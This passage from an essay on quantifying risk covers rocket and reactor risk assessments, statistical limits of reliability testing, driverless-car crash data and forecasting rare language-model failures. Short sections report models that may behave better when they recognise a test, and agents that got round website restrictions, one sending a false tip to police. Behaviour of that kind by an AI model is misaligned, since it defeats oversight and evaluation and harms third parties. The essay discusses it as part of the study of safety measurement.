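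Feynman had estimated unmodelled risk more simply for the Shuttle's main engines. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so he expected at least one surprise per engine in 500 missions. NASA's managers had put the probability of engine failure at 1 in 100,000. Feynman did not need a list of scenarios, but he had to assume that future surprises would resemble past ones.

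### Rockets without a PRA

Benjamin and colleagues extended their comparison to three other families of rocket. Engineers had done no PRA for most launchers of that era, so the known risk had to come from the failure record. The failure rate fell steeply at first, as engineers found and fixed design faults, and then declined slowly. Benjamin and colleagues treated the steep fall as the removal of unmodelled risk and the slow decline as known risk. For Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, the curve fitted to all failures starts at 72 per cent and the curve for known risk at 7.3 per cent, a ratio of about ten.

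| System | Total risk divided by known risk at the start | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Early Soyuz and Molniya | About 10 | The Soviet Union built them in extreme haste |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 | New combination of technologies, pressure on schedules |
| Atlas | About 3 | Moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta | About 1 | Engineers replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor |

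Five of Thor's first ten launches had failed, so Delta's engineers began with a good idea of what went wrong. For all four systems, total risk halved after about 40 flights.

The 40-flight figure fits the curves better than it fits the Shuttle's history. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after major events such as the two accidents. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, more debris struck the Shuttle and the calculated risk rose by about 80 per cent.

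For Soyuz and Atlas, the multiplier measures how much a rocket improved with experience, not how wrong a risk calculation was, because there was no calculation to compare. But such improvement may help explain why risk calculations underestimate early failures. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) examined 151 first and second flights of new or heavily modified American rockets, all from developers who had already flown other rockets successfully. They counted 15 failures, or about 1 in 10, and report that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) have historically predicted far fewer early failures. They attribute the difference to PRAs usually describing a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many of its design and installation errors. In their model, a hypothetical new rocket has a 1 in 7 chance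 of failing on its first flight and a 1 in 75 chance after ten successful flights.

Many of the causes missing from risk calculations are human errors, which a fault tree built from the failure rates of valves and engines would not include. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, reviews more than 50 failures and other serious incidents and finds that human errors outweighed faulty hardware. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed one wrong value into its flight software. Staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice the mistake, testers used default values instead of the real ones, and people at the launch site saw something odd but did not follow it up.

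Calculations have sometimes greatly overestimated risk. According to Jones, the early analysis that discouraged NASA from using the method put the Apollo programme's chance of success at less than 5 per cent. Yet six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven returned to Earth.

### Reactors

WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, calculated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in that time in which cores melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the calculated rate.

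Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate. If the rate in WASH-1400 were correct, the chance of three or more such accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would be about 4 per cent. The usual 95 per cent range for a count of three is from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 reactor-years, so the true rate could be slightly lower than WASH-1400 calculated or almost twelve times as high. More than 400 reactors have been grid-connected in most years since, which took the total past 20,000 reactor-years by about 2025 without another melted core. With those years included, the rate is about 1 in 6,700, or three times the calculated one, and the chance of at least three accidents if WASH-1400 was right rises to 8 per cent.

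The result also depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event started it, but three reactors melted there. (Their footnote mistakenly gives two reactors and a spent fuel pool.) Counting reactors instead of accidents raises the rate up to 2012 to about 1 in 3,000. A critic of WASH-1400 could also add partial meltdowns, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at two Saint-Laurent reactors in France in 1969 and 1980. A defender could remove Chernobyl, a Soviet design quite unlike the two American reactors that the study analysed. Counting only American reactors would leave just Three Mile Island from the list of three accidents.

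Benjamin and colleagues also tried to separate known from unmodelled risks. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which WASH-1400 had not covered, and Chernobyl to operators' actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. That leaves only Fukushima as a known risk, and one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the calculated rate. This classification is debatable, because WASH-1400 had covered the small leak and operator errors that also contributed to Three Mile Island. Benjamin and colleagues also concede that some people would call Fukushima an underestimated risk.

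They also give a multiplier of ten, rather than four, for the early years, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. Choosing a period that ends soon after an accident makes the accident rate look high, so four is the more reliable figure, though it is also uncertain.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Accident records take decades to accumulate, so a quicker check is to have several teams analyse the same plant and see whether they agree. Around the turn of the century, the European Union funded such an exercise, called ASSURANCE, in which seven teams from different European organisations each assessed the same ammonia storage site. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results.

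The seven teams differed widely on both how often ammonia would escape and how much harm it would do. Their estimates of how often some of the same releases would happen were orders of magnitude apart. When two teams differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even though no accident has shown which. The gap between teams gives only a minimum for the error, because all seven could have made the same mistake.

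The teams that worked with probabilities ranked the scenarios in much the same order, even though their frequency estimates differed greatly. Teams that looked only at how bad each accident could be sometimes produced a completely different ranking.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The multipliers for rockets and reactors come from systems whose calculated or observed risks lay between about 1 in 2 and 1 in 20,000. Some calculated risks are much smaller, such as a contractor's 1960s estimate of 1 in 10¹⁶ a year for a reactor catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) explains why nobody should take such a number at face value.

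Let *X* be the accident and *A* the claim that the analysis is sound. Either the analysis is sound or it isn't, so the probability of the accident has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The analyst's result is only P(X | A), the probability of the accident if the analysis is sound. Suppose it is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that 1 analysis in 1,000 of this kind has a serious flaw, and that when the analysis is flawed the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

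- If the analysis is sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion = about 1 in a billion
- If it is flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in a million
- Total: about 1 in a million

The total risk is a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw in the analysis. Adding safeguards until the calculated risk falls to 1 in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total. But if the calculated risk were 1 in 100, the possibility of a flaw would hardly matter, because it would add only 1 in a million.

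A calculation can be wrong because of a false assumption, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. They had assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the reaction, but it contributed so much that the bomb released 15 megatons.

The two new inputs are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments are flawed. It is harder to estimate how likely an accident would be if the argument failed, just as it is hard to say how probable the evidence would be under "something else". We can still use the formula to show that a figure is too small to trust, even when we can't calculate a better one. A second, independent analysis helps because both would have to be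 flawed, but if the two share an assumption, the same mistake can undermine both.

For tiny risks, this formula gives a very different answer from the multiplier of Benjamin and colleagues, which raises 1 in a billion only to 1 in 200 million. Benjamin and colleagues defend using a ratio by arguing that fixing a known danger often reduces unknown ones too. After the *Columbia* accident, for instance, NASA began inspecting the heat shield in orbit for foam damage, which could also reveal damage from meteoroids. They accept that this works only when the fix is general. Their data contain nothing close to 1 in a billion, so a multiplier of five is no guide to how wrong such a figure might be.

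### Totals and rankings

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that experts would ever let accidents count against reactor risk calculations. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2014) describes four arguments they use to defend the calculations after a disaster: the calculation, properly understood, never ruled the accident out; the accident has no bearing on other reactors; people broke the rules; or engineers have since corrected the fault. Each argument can be true in a particular case, but if experts always accept one of them, no accident can ever show that the calculations are unreliable. This can easily happen, as in the reactor count, where WASH-1400 looks accurate once Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are excluded as outside the study's scope. Even so, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that engineers need to allow for more risk than they calculate.

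In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer extended the argument to airliners. Regulators expect catastrophic system failures in airliners to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. Downer accepts that modern airliners are extremely safe but doubts that calculations established this. He credits manufacturers' long habit of changing designs slowly and learning from a huge number of flights, including those that crashed. Reactors are fewer and more varied, so their engineers cannot learn in the same way.

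Downer is right that the reactor record cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 20,000, but it can rule out some figures. WASH-1400's estimate was wrong by a factor of roughly ten at most, even using the count of accidents least favorable to it. Chernobyl showed that the 1960s contractor's lower figure was wrong by many powers of ten, even though that figure was for a catastrophic release, which is rarer than a core melt.

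George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended PRA on other grounds. In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), he argued that PRA is mainly valuable for showing which of thousands of possible failures deserve attention. He said managers should treat the results as one input among several and not base a decision on the total risk figure alone. He acknowledged that the method handles some things badly, including software, human behaviour during an accident and an organisation's safety culture.

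The evidence partly supports him. The ASSURANCE teams that used probabilities agreed far more closely on the ranking than on the frequencies. The early Shuttle study that Jones describes ranked the boosters as the top risk years before one destroyed *Challenger*. After *Columbia*, NASA's PRA helped it compare the remaining dangers. Between two versions of the model, debris at launch fell from first place to third because of less foam loss and new ways to inspect and repair the heat shield. Meteoroids and orbital debris moved up to first.

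Ranking risks correctly requires roughly correct probabilities. Under Benjamin and colleagues' assumptions about which risks were known, a probabilistic risk assessment done just before *Challenger* would have ranked launch debris third and booster failure sixth. These were actually the two greatest dangers and together made up most of the risk.

NASA sets limits on the probability of losing a crew and compares the calculated probability with those limits. In its report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on their early flights.

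## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

Testing a new system before its first real use can reveal failures that nobody imagined, because testing, unlike a PRA, doesn't require a list of scenarios. But the safer a system has to be, the more trials its makers need to show that it is safe enough, and for systems with the strictest safety requirements, those trials would take centuries.

### The rule of three

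Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its trials, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a record would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

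p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. The result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. After 1,000 such trials, the system might still fail 3 times in 1,000.

After n tests without a failure, the 99 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure is about 4.6/n, compared with 3/n for a 95 per cent bound. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) applies this to the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size on the software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in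 England.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the system stays the same and that the tester notices every failure. Even one failure in *n* trials raises the bound from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

### One in a billion

The computers that control airliners have to be far more reliable than a reactor's shutdown software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. Large fleets help justify such strict requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a critical system fails only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft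 carries many such systems.

A computer that barely meets Butler and Finelli's requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The middle column of the table shows their calculation of how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. The last column uses the rule of three to show how long the computers would have to run without failing.

| Computers on test | Average wait for one failure | Failure-free running for a 95 per cent bound |
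|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

Systems of this kind are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Running the software faster than real time can shorten testing in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could complete the single-computer test in about 16 months instead of 1.14 million years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and has little processing time to spare. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks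 the results is correct.

### Debugging records

Developers find and fix many faults before they release a program. Reliability growth models use the record of those repairs as further evidence, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extending it into the future. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its developers removed one bug, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they removed six. If the trend continued, it would meet the airliner requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

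Debugging slows down like this because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults in some large systems would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. As developers work through the faults, each one takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less of the risk. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures reached 289 seconds after testers had run the system for 22 times that long. When the average reached 1,054 seconds, the total running time was 70 times the new average.

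A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and earlier tests provide no evidence about it. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the time it has run without failure since the last change.

### Backup programs

Engineers who cannot show that one program is reliable enough might run three, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million, a rate that testers can check. If the failures are independent, two or more programs will fail on the same input only about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that this low rate depends on the assumption of independence.

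*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write their own version of a program that read simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been tested on several million cases.

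Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other, so the cause was not a common teacher.

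This is common-cause failure in software, and it reduced the benefit of voting but did not eliminate it. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program, chosen at random, failed on about 700 cases in a million. In a random group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 cases in a million. That rate is 19 times lower than for a single program, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have been about 1 in a million.

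Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program and that other problems might give different results. Engineers could try to measure the dependence between the actual programs they plan to use, but this would again require impractically long tests. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who concluded from this that the programs were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

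Littlewood describes a more promising kind of backup, one simple enough that it may have no design faults. Sizewell B has a complex main protection system, with 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired one behind it. Engineers may be able to gather good evidence that the simple system has no design faults, perhaps including a formal proof. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is flawed, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about 1 in a million. This calculation still assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, but Littlewood finds this easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently.

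Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make code easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are using these models to write many versions of the same program. Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than the versions written by 27 students did.

### What the tester believed beforehand

A Bayesian can combine a clean test with whatever else is known about the system. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *t₀* hours without a failure, this observer's credence that the system will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

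t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. The same starting belief also lets the observer read the rule of three as a 95 per cent credence that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is that ignorant, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 46 per cent, and in another at 49.9 per cent. Nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief rather than the test.

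The developers' methods can support a starting belief that a program is reliable, but not a very strong one. Even if a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fall short, and few methods have even that record. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several powers of ten that airliners need.

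Many readers took them to have set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no claim is credible. In 2011 they replied that they had set no such limit, and that it would be absurd to apply one limit to everything from a few lines of code in a reactor to a national air traffic control system. A limit applies to a claim and a level of confidence taken together. The table shows how many trials without failure each pair needs if the observer starts with no prior knowledge.

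| Claim: the system fails on fewer than | 50 per cent confidence | 95 per cent confidence | 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 trial in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 trial in a million | 700,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 trial in a billion | 700 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more trials, while showing that the failure rate is ten times lower always takes ten times as many. How far down the table engineers can go depends on what a trial costs and how quickly they can run it.

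### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has gone further down that table than most makers of AI systems that could kill someone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. It puts the difference at 841 injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

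With 185 events, the random error is small. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 79 and 85 per cent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a large gap. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

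Empty cars may bias the comparison with human drivers in Waymo's favour. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it. But that can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

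Death rates are much harder to measure. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. If we take the rate as exactly one, then by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill less often than human drivers. A record of 271 million miles would fall just short even if it contained no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles, and with two, to about 630 million.

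Waymo could drive these distances, but that would show only that its cars are better than human drivers, not by how much. To estimate the reduction in deaths as precisely as the reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would need to record a similar number of events, about 185 deaths. If its cars kill 82 per cent less often than people do, that would take about 100 billion miles.

The cars would also have to stay the same for all that time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Under Littlewood's strict rule, each software update would set the count back to zero. That seems too harsh for a small update to a system with a long record, but there is no agreed way to decide how much of the old record still applies.

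A good average can also hide poor performance in unusual conditions. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

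According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November incidents, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes. They are evidence about how often a car that reaches a construction zone mishandles it. Miles driven outside construction zones are almost irrelevant to that rate. The three cars at Burlingame are not three independent trials, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

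### Language models in tests and in use

Each trial of a language model costs little to run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. At that rate, a developer could collect the 3 billion failure-free trials in the bottom row of the table within days of release. For language models, the main weakness of the rule of three is its assumptions.

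The first assumption is that trials resemble actual use. People keep finding new tasks for a model, and a failure rate measured on medical questions may be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it manages a company's files. Test questions also often resemble one another. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 100 questions, 1,000 answers without a failure may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 1,000.

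Hostile users make it even harder to demonstrate safety by testing, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to explain how to make a poison. Someone typing at random would hardly ever find it, but an attacker can search for it, use it every time and pass it on. The failure rate on random queries is then a poor guide to the harm.

A clean record also loses much of its value each time developers replace the model. Unlike a pump or a flight-control program, a model may recognise a test. Developers have found models writing that a scenario looks artificial, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

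### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to get more information from each test. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even when it was tiny. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

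They found a regular pattern. Write the highest probability as 1 in 10ᵏ. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, *k* shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, so *k* is 6, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so *k* is 4. Each tenfold step multiplies *k* by two-thirds, and the tester can continue the series without running any more queries:

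| Number of queries | k | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test rather than to just two. The tester can then forecast that a harmful answer is likely in wider use, even if they have never seen one. Under the rule of three, the same 1,000 queries without a failure would show only that the average failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

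The method uses the probability of a harmful answer to measure a system's margin of safety. Littlewood and Strigini thought software had no such measure. Mechanical engineers can overload a part to see how much margin it has, but a conventional program gives a right or wrong answer and no sign of how close it came to failing.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time in the most favourable case they highlight, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler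 statistical method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from a model and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the key word more than half the time. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error was about 5 percentage points. However, a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

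Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something nobody has observed, and about as good as in many of the rocket and reactor calculations. But Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. They forecast to at most 1,000 times the number of queries tested, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires forecasting to a million times that number. They think the trend would continue, but in one of their experiments the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they forecast further.

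### Failures that nobody notices

Forecasts and failure-free records both depend on someone recognising failures when they happen. This is difficult for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, often with software tools. Knight and Leveson could check every answer against a trusted program, but nobody has such a program for an AI agent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases a model met a restriction and found a way around it when it should have stopped. In July, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable",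 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anyone counting failures during those two months would have left this one out. Under the rule of three, a clean record of *n* trials limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/n. If testers notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit on the rate of all failures rises to 3/(d × n). If they notice one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean tasks are consistent with a rate of up to 30 failures in 10,000, rather than 3. A developer can estimate *d* by planting known failures and counting how many its staff and monitoring software catch, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

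## Can complexity be measured, and would the measure reveal the risk?

When engineers cannot run enough tests on a system, a good measure of its design's complexity might help them judge the risk, because complex systems seem to have more ways to fail than simple ones. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, agreed that critical software should be simple, but he found "no satisfactory measures of complexity". Researchers had not agreed on how to tell which of two programs is more complex. The few measures they had proposed in fact measured size, and nobody had found a useful link between those measures and how dependably a program works.

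### Counting the forks in a program

The best-known measure is the cyclomatic number, which the American mathematician Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent routes through a program. The easiest way to find it is to count the places where the program can go one of two ways, and add one. Here is a small program for the emergency pumps of a reactor:

```
read water_level, pressure
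if water_level < 2 or pressure < 50:
    for each pump:
        start pump
        if pump is not running:
            sound alarm
```

The two *ifs* and the *for* are forks. The *or* is a fork too, because the computer checks the pressure only if the water level is high enough. These six lines of code therefore have four forks, and adding one gives a cyclomatic number of 5. The number would still be 5 if the programmer had typed "stop pump" instead of "start pump".

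Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, tested how closely the cyclomatic number follows program length. They measured 17.6 million functions, the small units that make up a program, written in Java and 6.3 million in C. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

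| Comparison with length | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Single functions, without the longest 0.1 per cent | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Totals of the functions in each file | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| The same totals, on logarithmic scales | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Landman and colleagues found 33 earlier studies, most of which reported values above 0.5, and some above 0.9. Part of the difference comes from adding up the cyclomatic numbers of all the functions in a file. Each function adds at least one to the total, so a file with many functions scores high however simple they are. Landman and colleagues conclude that the cyclomatic number is not just another count of lines. They are right about single functions, but the total for a whole file is close to being one.

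A complexity measure can differ from code length and still fail to predict faults. Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, found that for a large class of software the cyclomatic number is only a proxy for lines of code, which often predict better. Shape of Code reached much the same conclusion in 2023. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil reviewed other researchers' statistical models based on size and complexity and, according to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, concluded that such models cannot predict defects accurately from those measures alone.

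Records of how people developed a program, such as how often they changed each file, seem to predict faults after release better than any measurement of the code. But *New Directions*, from Fenton's group, reports that one such record, the number of defects found before release, does not by itself predict how many will appear afterwards. A high count may mean that the code is bad or that the testers were thorough. Even an accurate count of faults would not give a failure rate, because some faults cause failures thousands of times more often than others.

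### The shortest description

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov helped develop a definition of complexity that does not depend on anyone's choice of what to count. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A line of code can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that string has a low *K*. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of nearly a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

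Unfortunately, no program can calculate *K* for every string. The proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program C calculates *K* for any string, and that C is 10 million bits long.
2. Write a program P that goes through all strings in order, runs C on each, and prints the first one whose *K* is above a billion bits. There must be one, because only finitely many programs have a billion bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string.
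3. P consists of C, a short loop and the number one billion, so it is only slightly longer than 10 million bits.
4. P therefore prints a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is impossible.

If C were longer, the same argument would work with a number larger than a billion. File-compression software can give an upper limit on *K*, but no general method can find how far below that limit *K* is.

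Kolmogorov complexity would be a poor measure of danger even if people could calculate it. A command that erases a disk is a few characters long, while a file of random noise has almost the highest complexity possible for its size and does nothing.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow looked for complexity in whole systems, including the people who run them. He sorted technologies by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if separate faults can combine in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if each step follows the last so fast, and with so little slack, that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it, and he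 called such accidents normal.

Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow classed nuclear plants and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. He thought dams were tightly coupled but simple, and universities were complex but loosely coupled, so a university's mistakes seldom spread quickly.

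Perrow admitted that he had placed the systems using his own judgement and knew no reliable way to measure either property. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, criticised the theory for this in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). Without agreed criteria, two analysts can place the same plant differently, and nobody can show which is right.

Perrow's defenders can reply that people often rank things usefully before they can measure them, and some have tried to measure complexity. Frederick Wolf scored American oil refineries for complexity and reported in 2001 that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. As with software, it is hard to separate complexity from size, because a complex refinery usually has more equipment that can leak.

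Even a reliable score would not give an accident rate. Airliners have become far safer since 1984 without becoming simpler or more loosely coupled. Perrow's two properties are more useful for deciding what to look for, such as a gauge that could mislead operators when they have no time to check it.

### Does probability fail for complex systems?

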